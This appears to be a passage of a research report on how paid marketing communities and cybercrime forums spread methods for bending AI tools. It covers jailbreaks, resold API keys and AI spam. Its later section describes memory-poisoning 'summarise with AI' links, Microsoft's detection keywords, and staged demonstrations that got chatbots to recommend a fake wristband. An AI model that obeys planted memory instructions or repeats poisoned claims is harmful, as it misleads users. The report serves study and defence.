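# How Paid Online Practitioner Communities Spread Techniques for Bending AI Tools

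## What these communities are and how they make money

People who sell things online have long gathered to share advice on getting traffic, meaning visitors who might buy something or look at an advertisement. Many of them work in search engine optimisation (SEO), which means making pages rank higher in search results. "Black hat" SEO breaks the search engine's rules, for instance by setting up networks of fake sites that link to one another. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, these sellers have also used AI to write pages, make videos and run accounts. Some now sell generative engine optimisation (GEO), which aims to get a brand or page mentioned in AI assistants' answers.

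A practitioner community is a forum, membership, chat group or course whose members share methods for making money or gaining reach online. It is paid if it charges for entry, higher tiers, or methods and tools sold inside. A technique is anything one member can pass to another and expect to work again, such as a prompt (the written instruction a user gives an AI model), a workflow, a plugin or a way of running many accounts at once.

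### Where techniques change hands

Open forums are the easiest venue to study. Anyone can join BlackHatWorld, a forum for SEO and online money-making, for free, and the owners charge for upgrades. The forum gets thousands of posts a day, according to BlackHatWorld's *About Black Hat World*. As of May 2025, BlackHatWorld's *What Are the BHW Membership Levels and How Do I Achieve Them?* listed a Premium tier at $97 a year, a "Jr VIP" tier at $147 and Marketplace Seller status at $749, plus $30 for each sales thread that a Jr VIP opens or edits. Members need 60 days on the forum and 100 posts to become Jr VIPs, but sellers who pay the $749 can skip the wait. Jr VIPs also get access to hidden forums, according to BlackHatWorld's *What Is the Difference Between Jr VIP and Premium Membership?*, so a reader who never pays sees only part of the site.

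Paid communities often use Skool, a platform where anyone can set up a group with a discussion board and courses and charge for entry. The figures below come from Skool's public directory, *Discover Communities or Create Your Own*, as of 6 November 2026.

| Group | Members | Listed price | What the owners offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Video Bootcamp | 30,400 | $9 a month | AI video and images for adverts, social media and films |
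| Claude Code Club | 10,000 | $9 a month | Websites, agents and content built with Anthropic's Claude |
| AI Profit Boardroom | 3,500 | $49 a month | Making money and growing a business with AI |
| Maker School | 2,800 | $184 a month | A first AI automation client in 90 days, or a refund |
| AI SEO: Rank Expand Academy | 1,100 | $99 a month | A first AI SEO client in 90 days, or a refund |
| Online Business Club | 734 | $599, no period given | A first $10,000 a month with AI |

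If every member paid the listed price, Maker School would take in about $515,000 a month, nearly twice as much as AI Video Bootcamp, which has far more members. The number of members who actually pay the listed price is unknown.

A listing also isn't evidence of misuse or results. A September 2025 copy of the Skool listing for *AI Automation Academy X* showed one member, a $49 monthly fee, over 50 ready-made templates and a headline about earning more than $20,000 a month.

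Chat groups on Discord and Telegram are harder to describe, because many are not publicly listed and admit people only by invitation or after payment. One of the few accounts of a paid chat group comes from Tang and Wikström, media researchers at Queensland University of Technology, who interviewed a seller called Xiaonan. He ran six TikTok accounts, each with more than 100,000 followers. Members of his group paid for his most effective prompts, headlines and hashtags, and for tricks to avoid platform rules. He told the researchers that many of the people taking his course were housewives, students and people without work.

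Buyers can also purchase products outright. Courses can cost thousands of dollars, while prompt documents sell for a few tens of dollars. Shops sell plugins, which add functions to a website or browser, and automation templates, which a buyer loads into a tool such as n8n to link apps and AI models. In practice, sellers bundle these products. In *The paid AI Skool community is officially open*, Hiewobea-Nyarko advertised a $49 membership to her group that included courses, prompts, templates, "plug-and-play workflows" and a weekly question session.

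### Three ways to bend an AI tool

Bending an AI tool covers three different activities: getting the system to do what its developer forbids, getting it to do what its developer did not intend, and using permitted outputs for a forbidden purpose.

One way to bend an AI tool is to steer the answers it gives other people. Suppose a company puts a "summarise with AI" button on its website, and the button also tells the visitor's AI assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. When the visitor asks for a recommendation weeks later, the assistant favours the company because of an instruction the visitor never typed.

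Another way to bend an AI tool is to get around a refusal or a usage limit. Developers train models to refuse some requests and add other safeguards (measures that limit misuse), such as filters, usage caps and account checks. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a marketer who wants fake customer reviews might keep disguising the request in different ways until the model complies. Usage limits hinder people who produce in bulk, and Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, found users of cybercrime forums looking for cheap premium accounts to get past these limits.

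The last kind needs no trick on the model. A user asks the model for a short story and puts it behind the paywall at Medium, a publishing site that forbids earning money from AI-generated work. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform rules, found the same outright ban at Reddit and at Pixiv, a site for artists. Scale can also be the problem. Tang and Wikström describe creators who use an "account matrix" of several or even dozens of accounts to show translated copies of popular videos to viewers in different countries. Whether that breaks a rule depends on the platform.

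These differences matter for red-teaming, in which people or programs test an AI system by trying to make it misbehave. A tester can see a refusal fail within a single conversation, but would find nothing wrong with the short story, because the text is harmless and the breach happens on somebody else's website.

Much of what practitioner communities teach does not involve bending AI tools. Skool's directory has many groups about Facebook advertising, cold calling and running an online shop, and most of the AI groups in the table advertise skills that any employer might pay for. Many other practices fall into a grey area. For 404 Media's *Inside the Economy of AI Spammers Getting Rich by Exploiting Disasters*, a reporter questioned the people behind an account that posted fake videos of the Los Angeles fires and sold a guide to its methods. Most commenters had plainly not realised that the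 footage was AI-generated, but every fire video carried an "AI Info" label, as the reporter acknowledged.

### Why a technique need not work to be worth selling

Selling a technique that reliably makes money can hurt the seller's own income, because each buyer becomes a competitor. Eventually the technique reaches saturation, when so many people use it that it is no longer profitable. Someone who sells it anyway may have found that teaching pays better, or may be selling a method that has started to fail. Hughes and colleagues saw something like the end of this cycle on cybercrime forums, where developers sold their methods and people gave them away once the methods had lost enough of their effectiveness.

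Most of the ways these communities make money don't depend on the buyer's success. Members pay a fee before they have tried anything. Sellers earn an affiliate commission when a member buys a recommended tool, whether or not the member makes money with it. The forum owner who charges $30 for a sales thread keeps the fee whatever is for sale. *Build a Skool Community That Pays with the $9/m Plan (New Video)* (2025), a post for would-be group owners, bases its income target on the number of members. It suggests that 143 members can bring in a first $1,000, which works out at about $7 each, and that the owner can then move on to "higher offers".

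Monthly fees put some pressure on sellers, because disappointed members leave. Pirate Wires' *Inside the Amazon Slop King's $3M Hustle* (2025) is a rare report from inside a paid community. It follows Tommi Pedruzzi, who had claimed in a viral post to have made $3 million selling books on Amazon without writing a word, and who charged $99 a month to teach his AI-based method. Over the few weeks of reporting, membership fell from 304 to 273. The members the reporter could trace had made a few hundred dollars at most, or nothing yet. A course that charges its whole fee upfront faces this pressure only through refunds.

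Pedruzzi's own income is harder to determine. When pressed for proof, he said the $3 million was his total revenue since 2019, and that he took in $1.2 million a year, a "substantial part" of it from the course. But 304 members at $99 a month is about $360,000 a year, so most of the $1.2 million would have to come from elsewhere. Most of the books that the reporter could link to him seemed to sell a few copies a month, if any. Either he has better-selling books that the reporter did not find, or the $1.2 million figure is wrong. Pedruzzi would not name his books, so outsiders cannot tell which.

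He also told his students to keep their titles and keywords secret. This is reasonable, since a rival can copy a profitable niche in days, but secrecy also keeps up the price of a method and stops members from checking one another's success. When a sceptic in the group asked whether anyone was making money, a member who presented himself as a success said he had screenshots to prove it but refused to share the details.

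Sellers still need publicity to attract members, so they publicize their results but keep their methods private. Xiaonan told more than 1,000 viewers of a livestreamed tutorial that he had earned over $5,500 from TikTok in one July, but he kept his best prompts for the paid group. An outsider who sees only the public material will therefore find many income claims but few techniques, and many of those techniques probably no longer work as well as they did.

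### Income claims and "forbidden" prompts

These income claims deserve very little trust. In August, Daily Dot's *X Creator Says Claude AI Can Generate $3,000 to $10,000 Monthly* (2026) covered a typical one, that anyone could earn that much every month from AI-generated "shadow accounts" on Instagram. A week earlier, Tom's Guide's *If this 22-year-old made $400,000 over the weekend, why can't I?* had described a flood of AI-generated millionaire stories on social media, including one about "Mira", an online personality with 30 million weekly views and a drinks sponsor.

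Proof of earnings is cheap to fake. For 404 Media's *How I Bought a Private Jet By Selling $10 Subscriptions*, a reporter rented a photo studio built to look like a private jet cabin for $65 an hour. An app sent fake payment alerts to his phone at a rate he set with a slider, and a fake dashboard imitating the payments company Stripe's showed $2.7 million for the year. According to 404 Media's *LARPING*, influencers use such dashboards to sell get-rich-quick courses. A screenshot of earnings is therefore almost worthless as evidence that a technique works.

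The word "forbidden" is also an unreliable sign that a prompt bypasses safeguards. When posts about forbidden ChatGPT prompts spread across Threads, Meta's text-based social network, Covucci tested some of them for *Forbidden ChatGPT prompts flood Threads*. One asked the model to act as an SEO expert and plan a blog that earns passive income. Another asked for a business position that goes against industry practice. No safeguard blocks either request. One of the accounts behind the posts was selling a prompt pack for $47. *The AI Guru Trick That Keeps Working* (MrDon1, 2026) describes a similar case involving a $27 PDF of "secret" Claude prompts. It is weaker evidence because the writer relied on Claude's own answer to call the prompts public, and the post appeared on a platform that sells rival training.

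Searching these venues for misuse with words like "secret" or "jailbreak" will therefore bring up a lot of advertising for ordinary business prompts. Real techniques can appear openly under unremarkable headlines about income. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes a YouTube video in which a creator explains how he made a viral AI advertisement for a liver supplement, starting from a script he had copied from another account. The YouTube video's title promised only to show how one video had made him $67,420.

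### Cases against sellers, and how little is known about closed groups

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, has acted against several sellers of AI business courses and services. In April 2026 it announced that Publishing.com and its two principals would pay $1.5 million to settle charges over programs that included AI Publishing Academy, a self-publishing course costing up to $1,995. Free online videos drew people in. The agency alleged that most buyers never earned what the advertising promised, and that the company gave prizes and cash for positive testimonials and sometimes made refunds conditional on them. That last allegation is a reason to be cautious about five-star ratings on any course page.

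The FTC sued Growth Cave, a larger operation, in February 2025, alleging that it had taken about $50 million from consumers, mainly by selling a course on how to sell courses. According to the complaint, most buyers never made a sale, and the owners used the buyers' money to pay for the lavish lives they showed off as proof. After a rebrand in March 2024, one owner began selling an "AI-fueled" program, PassiveApps, and allegedly reused the old course's testimonials word for word. The company also had "AI software" that would supposedly automate nearly all the work of setting up and running a course, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the FTC alleged users had to upload material by hand. Under the settlement the FTC announced in January 2026, the owners may never again sell business opportunities, and they face judgments of $48.6 million, partly suspended because they cannot pay.

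Air AI sold services to small businesses and entrepreneurs. According to the FTC complaint, the company took roughly $19 million in total, and the FTC (2025) said some customers had lost as much as $250,000. The case ended in March 2026 with a ban on marketing business opportunities (National Law Review, *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges*, 2026). Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Shuts Down AI-Driven Business Opportunity Scheme* lists other cases, including one involving a coaching program priced at up to $35,000.

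The charges in these cases concern false earnings claims, refunds and testimonials, and they don't establish whether any lesson taught people to bend an AI tool. Most of the facts are allegations that were never tested at trial because the parties settled. Still, complaints are among the few public documents that describe what people got for their money.

Hughes and colleagues could find no earlier systematic or community-scale study of how the cybercrime underground was taking up generative AI, and their own work covers cybercrime forums, not paid marketing groups. The evidence here on paid marketing groups consists of one reporter's account of a community of about 300 people, one set of interviews, the sellers' own sales pages and the FTC's complaints. All of it leans towards sellers who advertise prominently or whose customers complained. A small paid group with a technique that works,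 and members who want to keep it working, probably wouldn't appear in any of these sources.

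## What practitioners do with AI: evidence from forum records

Open forums have left a much fuller record. The most detailed account of AI use on them comes from Hughes and colleagues, who studied whether generative AI was changing cybercrime. They found that it had changed hacking very little, and that the people getting the most out of it were running spam blogs, bot accounts and passive-income schemes. These activities are similar to the business of paid marketing communities, which the study did not examine.

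### What the Cambridge study counted

The data come from CrimeBB, an archive at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre that holds more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages from over 15 years. Anyone can join the forums, which cover hacking, stolen accounts, cheating at video games, SEO fraud, romance scams and passive income.

Hughes and colleagues searched the archive for 13 terms, including "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept every thread (a post together with its replies) in which one appeared. This gave them 808,526 threads, of which 97,895 began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. The smaller figure is the number of threads to search for discussion of AI, not a count of AI use, because a thread qualified if a single reply contained one of the terms, and a word like "model" appears in many conversations about other things.

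The researchers sorted the pool with a topic model, a program that turns each thread into numbers representing its meaning and groups threads whose numbers are close. They labelled 11 of the resulting 122 topics as being about AI, and none of the 11 ever passed 100 threads in a month. The program also failed to assign a topic to 43.7% of the threads on one site's six AI boards. The monthly counts are therefore a better guide to when interest rose and fell than to how much AI use there was.

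Most of the findings come from reading forum discussions. Two researchers read 3,203 threads closely, and one of them went through more than 20,000 further discussions. A language model had selected 2,603 of those threads as being about AI-assisted coding, so the proportions within the closely read sample mean little.

They later extended the data to 10 July 2026 and read a new sample of 575 threads. The extension brought the pool to 175,290 threads and the number of topics to 142. The pool had taken three years to reach 98,000 threads, then grew by about 77,000 in seven months. Some of that growth may come from changes in what the archive collected.

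### Articles and e-books in bulk

Members of these forums used text and image generators mainly for get-rich-quick schemes and low-level fraud, most of which relied on automation long before ChatGPT.

Spam blogs are the clearest case. From 2024 onwards, forum members complained that their sites were earning less. They blamed users who had switched to chatbots and Google's AI summaries, which answer questions at the top of the search page so that fewer people click on anything. Many responded by publishing more, using models to write posts for ready-made website templates. One member explained how to turn a copied directory of local doctors into hundreds of pages of readable sentences, because a site of raw listings would count as "thin content" and could not carry advertising.

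These methods took work. In 2024, one member asked how anybody's fully AI-written blog was still growing after a recent Google update. Another replied that they wrote each paragraph themselves and had ChatGPT expand it, never letting it write a whole post.

E-books followed a similar pattern, and a free guide posted on an open forum the same year told readers how to make them. They were to pick a popular subject, ask ChatGPT for an outline and then for each chapter, paste the results into a document, add graphics and edit the text until it sounded human. Schemes like this often brought in only a few hundred dollars a week. Pedruzzi's members, by contrast, paid to learn a business built on the same kind of product.

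### Why falling returns lead to more output

A made-up example shows why people publish more when each page earns less. Suppose a spam page earns $2 a month and costs 50 cents a month to produce and host. A hundred pages make a monthly profit of $150. If income per page falls to $1, the profit on each page drops from $1.50 to 50 cents, and the operator needs 300 pages to make the same $150. If AI then cuts the cost of a page to 10 cents, the operator needs only 167 pages.

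But every competitor can make the same calculation. More pages don't bring more searches, so the same clicks spread over more pages and income per page falls again. Operators keep adding pages until a page earns barely more than it costs.

Hughes and colleagues attribute this saturation partly to rivals' output and partly to outside pressures, as Google's summaries took clicks away and the supply of potential fraud victims shrank. They think some of these businesses may become unprofitable, or may settle into a state where a few operators still make money. They leave open whether operators will go back to making fewer, better pages or flood the search results further, which would push more people towards chatbots and reduce clicks again.

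By 2026 something similar was happening to software. Forum members announced that they had finished programs with AI's help, then complained that they couldn't make money from them. Coding with AI had become the norm, so it no longer gave anyone much of an advantage.

### Why people stopped talking about article automation

Threads about automating articles peaked in the months after ChatGPT's release and then declined steadily. At first, users swapped strategies and reported successes. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the decline may reflect fairly successful adoption rather than lost interest, because users had less to ask about once the methods worked well.

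*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support. It draws on 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark web forum, from February 2018 to January 2026. On the hacking board, where AI came up most often, posts that mentioned it drew about as many comments as other posts. On the boards about stolen card data, where AI rarely came up, posts that mentioned it drew a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts, so people seem to find AI remarkable only until they are used to it.

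But the falling income that bloggers complained about would also produce a decline, as people gave up, and thread counts can't separate the two explanations, so the decline alone is weak evidence of success. There is also some tension in how Hughes and colleagues interpret silence, since they take less talk about article automation as a possible sign of success but the lack of talk about AI-written malware as a sign that it isn't working. Both readings could be right, because article automation had an early wave of shared methods and reported successes, and AI-written malware never did.

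### Bot accounts, romance fraud and faked images

Platforms catch bots partly by looking for repeated text and regular timing. Bot operators were already trying to hide these patterns before 2022, and Hughes and colleagues found good evidence that they had started using generative AI to do so, since a model can word every message differently. Avoiding detection still took a lot of manual work, and forum members advised one another to introduce automation slowly and do some of the posting by hand.

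In 2026 practitioners talked more about phone farms, which are collections of real phones controlled by one operator, and residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections. Both help operators get around restrictions that platforms tie to a particular device. Reddit bot accounts with good reputations may also be useful for early generative engine optimization (GEO), because chatbots draw on Reddit for their answers.

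Some romance fraudsters wanted to use AI to talk to more victims at once. Others used it to make a few conversations more convincing, or to get fake accounts past identity checks. One seller of faked sexual content said in early 2025 that he answered messages in a cloned voice, could produce a "verification" photo with the customer's name on it and, in rare cases, appeared on a live video call with an AI-generated face. Other members doubted how well such tools worked. One said a complicated question was enough to expose a chatbot handling messages by itself.

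Members described saturation here too, saying that potential victims had started talking to romantic chatbots instead and that the rest had become more suspicious. Some advised going back to real conversations with fewer people at higher prices. One told a seller who worked with a real woman to advertise that fact and charge more.

The most harmful trade that Hughes and colleagues describe is in sexualised images of real people. In spring 2023, one seller advertised making "any girl nude" for $1 a picture, or $75 for 90. The researchers argue that such a market suggests safeguards have some effect, because customers would not pay a specialist for something any mainstream tool would do. They propose tracking the price over time as a rough measure of how well safeguards work. It would be very rough, since competition between sellers or better freely available models could also lower the price.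 When xAI's Grok image generator allowed such pictures in early 2026, untrained users could make them at scale.

Hughes and colleagues also saw more requests and services in 2026 for removing the watermarks that mainstream AI tools add to images. These watermarks can help platforms and viewers recognise AI-generated images, so removing them is useful to almost anyone passing off a fake as real.

### Resold accounts and short-lived jailbreaks

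Threads about reselling OpenAI credits, which pay for use of the company's models, increased a few months after ChatGPT's release. Hughes and colleagues describe a lively trade in accounts on the main chatbot platforms, along with requests for help evading bans, much like the older trade in social media accounts. By 2026 many offers were scams, with sellers taking money for Claude access or upgrades they didn't have.

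*AI in the underground*, a 2026 review by researchers at the security company Sophos, describes similar offers. One seller advertised API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. (An API key is a code that lets a program use a model, with the use billed to an account.) Another offered access to several models at a low price. Both sellers were new to the marketplaces and quickly attracted interest and endorsements. This may reflect strong demand, or a scammer may have used a few fake accounts to create the appearance of it.

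Jailbreaks have been common on these forums since the start. *Hype vs. Reality*, a 2023 report by Sancho and Ciancaglini for the security company Trend Micro, describes a popular Hack Forums thread where users shared prompts for removing ChatGPT's restrictions. Sellers also offered chatbots supposedly built for crime. WormGPT cost €100 a month and lasted about two months before its author closed it, blaming bad publicity. FraudGPT cost $90 a month, and Sancho and Ciancaglini found no concrete proof that it worked. Evil-GPT cost $10 and, according to a user who claimed to have tested it, needed an OpenAI key to run.

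Hughes and colleagues found plenty of excitement about such products but no significant evidence that they helped beginners write working tools. The makers of one much-publicised chatbot eventually described it as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". Interest in these products has declined since early 2024, and members have largely gone back to jailbreaking mainstream models.

Jailbreaking has become harder. From late 2024, users complained that working jailbreaks were difficult to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. Some said that the Chinese model DeepSeek had weaker safeguards than its American rivals. Others turned to models they could run on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model. But those models were slower, needed expensive hardware and gave worse results. In 2026 jailbreaks were still a major concern on the forums,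 and the methods had become more elaborate.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards work mainly by adding work for people who misuse the tools. A jailbreak that lasts three days is enough for someone who wants ten pictures, but someone selling to hundreds of customers has to find and test a new one every week, and may have nothing to sell in between. The researchers accept that this will not stop a motivated attacker.

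This finding warrants some caution for two reasons. Developers can read open forums, so posting a jailbreak there may cause it to stop working quickly, while one shared only within a small group could last much longer. And a large share of what forum members do with AI, such as filling spam blogs, needs no jailbreak.

### What open forums may miss

Hughes and colleagues raise the main objections to their work. People who have found a profitable use for AI may keep quiet about it, and the archive doesn't cover private or invitation-only groups. Activity may also have moved to Discord, Telegram and YouTube, making the forums less important.

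They reply that forums are still large, active markets, where a real breakthrough made elsewhere would show up as tools, services or guides for sale. This argument is fairly convincing for malware, where developers have long made money by selling to less skilled users. It is less convincing for marketing techniques, and weakest for communities that charge for entry, because a seller with a method for getting cheap traffic could offer the guide in a paid group and never mention it on an open forum.

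Sophos found much the same on forums and some Telegram channels. Many users were struggling with basic setup, some were experimenting with jailbreaks, and others were sceptical or worried that AI would take their work. Its researchers thought only a limited number of criminals had generative AI in their toolkits. Since January 2026 they had also seen more offers to hire or work with people who could run AI for others, including "prompt engineers". One seller advertised AI-generated OnlyFans models for romance fraud, and others offered voice bots for fraudulent phone calls.

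The review gives selected posts and no counts, and Sophos did not check whether the advertised tools worked. Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies can gain from making threats look large, so the review's caution is more believable.

Sundriyal and colleagues found that only 0.30% of the posts and comments they collected from Dread mentioned AI. Of those mentions, 62% were on the hacking board, while the boards about attacking banks and laundering money had eight mentions between them. The researchers searched for 32 expressions, mostly the names of products and companies, so someone who used ChatGPT to write a phishing email and didn't mention it would not appear in the figures. Dread is also a forum about fraud, so its low numbers are weak evidence about people who sell spam blogs or run Facebook pages.

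### Paid lessons in AI-generated social media content

Paid teaching is easiest to see where it has produced political content. For *Hate for profit* (2025), ISD, which studies extremism and disinformation, worked with The Bureau of Investigative Journalism and found 89 Facebook pages and 39 groups linked to a network in Sri Lanka, with a combined audience of 1.6 million. More than 90% of the pages and groups featured content about migration to Britain, most of it very hostile, and at least some posts broke Facebook's rules on hateful speech. The investigators traced the network to an "online academy" that taught people how to make money on Facebook and featured the network's pages in its training videos.

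The lessons covered choosing an audience, using ChatGPT to find trending news and make content about it, and getting paid through Meta's programme for creators. According to ISD, the teacher said that political subjects were the most likely to go viral quickly, and that AI-generated short videos could go viral up to ten times faster than other content. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism identified him as Geeth Sooriyapura. In a video its reporters reviewed, he recommended the UK as an audience because people there "don't really like people from our countries".

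Sooriyapura claims to have made $300,000 from Facebook pages. Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation* reproduced an earnings screenshot he had shared, but this is weak evidence. IBTimes UK's *The Rise of AI-Generated Hate* puts the number of students at 2,500, which also needs independent confirmation. The audience figures are more reliable because ISD counted followers and members itself. Tamil Guardian reported that the pages and groups were linked to enrolled students as well as to him, so at least some of the teaching seems to have led to posts.

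It is harder to say how much AI contributed. The network's most viewed post, with 8.3 million views, showed a real anti-migrant rally. Its most popular AI-generated image, of soldiers at the cliffs of Dover, received 123,000 likes. The claim about going viral ten times faster comes from a man who had a financial interest in it, since he was selling lessons in how to do it.

*The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) describes a creator in Pakistan who said he had paid other creators to teach him how to make money from content. He said he had also watched YouTube tutorials, and he sent the reporters one that used Google's Gemini to find a news summary, the video editor CapCut to turn it into a video and ChatGPT to make the thumbnail. His Facebook page had 192,000 followers and, he said, earned him about $1,500 a month.

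He also said his English was too poor to understand his anti-Muslim videos. The reporters doubted he could have missed the visual clues, but the tutorial's method needs very little English. He now teaches his own students and says he doesn't charge them. Meta removed his accounts after the reporters flagged them.

This kind of teaching predates both cases. 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* reported that creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines were learning from YouTube influencers and guides sold on Telegram how to make AI spam. Tang and Wikström (2024), in *‘Side job, self-employed, high-paid’*, described a growing industry of middlemen who taught others to make it. McIntyre (2025), a reporter at The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, found that some accounts posting harmful AI videos also sold courses on how to go viral.

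The output has spread to other subjects. DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) describes pages that posted AI-generated scenes of petrol station queues and asked whether Britain should produce its own fuel again. *Facebook's News Slop Economy* (Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues, 2026) traced 340 pages that published fabricated news in Canada, the US, the UK and Europe to earn advertising money. A page does not show where its operator learned the method, so connecting it to a paid course requires an interview or a copy of the lessons.

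The evidence on AI influencers, invented people with AI-generated faces and their own social media accounts, is mostly forum talk and advertisements. Hughes and colleagues reproduce a thread from late 2023 in which one member bet that 4,995 of 5,000 people who tried it would fail, because the successful accounts had marketing companies, bots and advertising budgets behind them. Another member suggested selling a PDF tutorial, and a third said that a few of those who fail "become gurus and pretend they're successful".

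### Which activities to watch first

Nobody has measured these activities on a common scale, so the ranking below, from most to least prevalent on open forums, is a judgement. Visibility means how easily an outsider can see the activity or its results.

| Activity | Prevalence on open forums | Harm | Visibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Mass-produced articles, e-books and posts | High | Low for most items, high for hateful posts and fake news | High, because the output is public |
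| 2. Bot accounts made to look human | High | Medium | Low |
| 3. Sharing jailbreaks | High, though much of it is only talk | Depends on the request | High for posted jailbreaks, low for private ones |
| 4. Reselling AI accounts and credits | Medium | Low to medium | High, because sellers advertise |
| 5. Romance fraud with AI | Medium | High | Low, because conversations are private |
| 6. Early GEO | Low | Uncertain | Low |
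| 7. Removing image watermarks | Low, but rising in 2026 | Medium | Medium |
| 8. Sexualised images of real people | Unclear, probably low | Very high | Medium, because sellers advertise but buyers may not publish |

Sexualised images probably deserve attention first, even though they are at the bottom of the table and spam blogs are the most prevalent use. Hughes and colleagues also consider harassment a more urgent problem than AI's effects on traditional cybercrime. Romance fraud should come next, because it does serious harm and few outsiders will come across it by accident. For political content, the courses may be a better target than the pages, since one academy had links to 128 Facebook pages and groups.

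## How marketers manipulate the answers AI assistants give

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) was still a minor topic on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, but it is the best documented of the marketing techniques. Companies sell it openly, anyone can see its results by asking an AI assistant, and researchers can test it with invented products. The evidence here comes from public websites, email traffic, online shops and experiments, and none from inside a paid community.

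### How an assistant finds its sources

When someone asks an AI assistant to recommend a home internet provider, it usually writes its own search queries, retrieves a set of pages, ranks them and composes an answer from a few of them. *What Drives AI Citations?* (Chen and Koudas, 2026) recorded these steps by repeatedly sending 651 questions about US home internet to a small OpenAI model with a web search tool. On average, the model wrote about four queries for each question, consulted 26 pages and cited three. It cited only pages that its search had returned. It cited 44% of the pages its search ranked first, but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th.

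A marketer can try to get a page into the search results, or rewrite it so that the model is more likely to use it. The model's answers also depend on its training, which outsiders can't easily change. In 46% of cases where ChatGPT named a brand that the user hadn't mentioned, none of the pages it cited named that brand.

Many assistants also have a memory, which stores facts and instructions between conversations. If a user tells an assistant to answer formally, for example, it will still do so next month. Anyone else who can get an instruction into that memory can influence later answers without having a page in the search results.

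### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Recommendation poisoning means planting an instruction so that an AI assistant later favours a company or source. In February 2026, security researchers at Microsoft published a study of links to AI assistants seen in email traffic over 60 days. They found about 50 distinct prompts designed to do this, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. The companies were all real businesses, and one sold security products.

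The technique relies on an ordinary feature of most major assistants, which accept links that open the assistant with a prompt already filled in. A "summarise with AI" button can use such a link to slip in the request to remember the company. The most aggressive prompts were meant to put whole paragraphs of advertising into the assistant's memory.

Companies in unrelated industries used very similar wording, which the researchers traced to publicly available tools. CiteMET, a package on npm (a public library of code for websites), supplied ready-made buttons, as did website plugins. Sellers promoted such tools as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs" (large language models, the technology behind these assistants).

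Whoever came up with this technique had to know that assistants accept prompts in links, that they store memories, and what sort of wording they will store. Someone who installs a plugin doesn't need to know any of this, and may not realise what the button is meant to add to the assistant's memory. Packaging the technique as a plugin also makes it easier to detect, because everyone who installs the same tool starts with the same phrases.

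Microsoft's search pattern matches links that lead to an AI assistant and contain a prompt with words such as "remember", "trusted source", "in future conversations" or "cite". Microsoft published versions for its own security software that search emails, workplace chat messages and records of clicks, and noted that the same approach works on browser histories and other records of web addresses.

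A match only shows that someone received or clicked on a link. The user has to check the assistant's saved memories to find out whether it stored anything. The pattern will also flag some harmless links, such as one that asks for a summary with citations, and it will miss instructions that use different words. The study covered only links in email, so it would have missed any button that nobody emailed. The count of 31 companies is therefore a minimum, and it can't be used to estimate what share of businesses do this.

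The study also does not establish how often the technique works. Microsoft cautioned that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases earlier reported behaviour could no longer be reproduced. Its example of a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract on the advice of a poisoned assistant is hypothetical. Microsoft has commercial reasons to stress both the danger and the defences, since it sells security software and makes Copilot, one of the assistants targeted.

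### An imaginary wristband and a hot-dog champion

On 15 March 2026, China's state broadcaster CCTV used its annual consumer rights programme to expose GEO services. In a demonstration, an industry insider bought software called the Liqing GEO Optimization System online and used it to promote a nonexistent smart wristband, the Apollo-9. According to the China Media Project, which analyses Chinese media, the wristband's supposed features included "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black hole-level battery life". The insider also generated reviews by fictional customers and endorsements from fictional experts.

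Cheng (2026) reported in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* that the demonstration used more than a dozen promotional articles. Within hours, two mainstream AI models were recommending the wristband to people who asked about smart wearable devices. According to the China Media Project, multiple platforms were recommending it three days later.

Services like this are fairly cheap. Lv reported in *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* that one provider charged 3,600 yuan (about $520) a quarter to promote a single keyword, and promised that the client would appear in several models' recommendations within seven working days. Other services cost up to 32,800 yuan (about $4,800) for three months. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and guaranteed a place in the top three on any AI platform, though it could not keep that guarantee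 if four clients sold the same kind of product.

ByteDance said that such systems had not affected its chatbot, Doubao. Alibaba said that they did not affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. That may be true, but a model that reasons well can still give a wrong answer if it relies on a false article.

A BBC reporter had done something similar a few weeks earlier, with a single article. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the reporter's account of spending 20 minutes on a post for a personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The post put the reporter first and cited a made-up championship. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and Google's AI search summaries (AI Overviews) were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not. Some answers mentioned that the article might be a joke, so the reporter added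 a line saying that it was not satire, and for a while the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously.

The assistants had probably found the article through search. Despite Schneier's title, this was almost certainly not training data poisoning, because developers don't retrain their models within a day. The difference affects the remedy, since a search engine can drop a false page, but a false claim in the training data can stay in a model until the developer replaces that model.

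The hot-dog test was also easy, because hardly anyone else had written about the subject and an assistant that searched for it would have found little except the fake article. The Apollo-9 result would be more worrying, because many real companies compete to be recommended when someone asks about smart wearables. But it comes from a demonstration staged for television, and the published accounts don't say how many times anyone asked the chatbots or how often they left out the wristband.

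### What it takes to get a false claim cited

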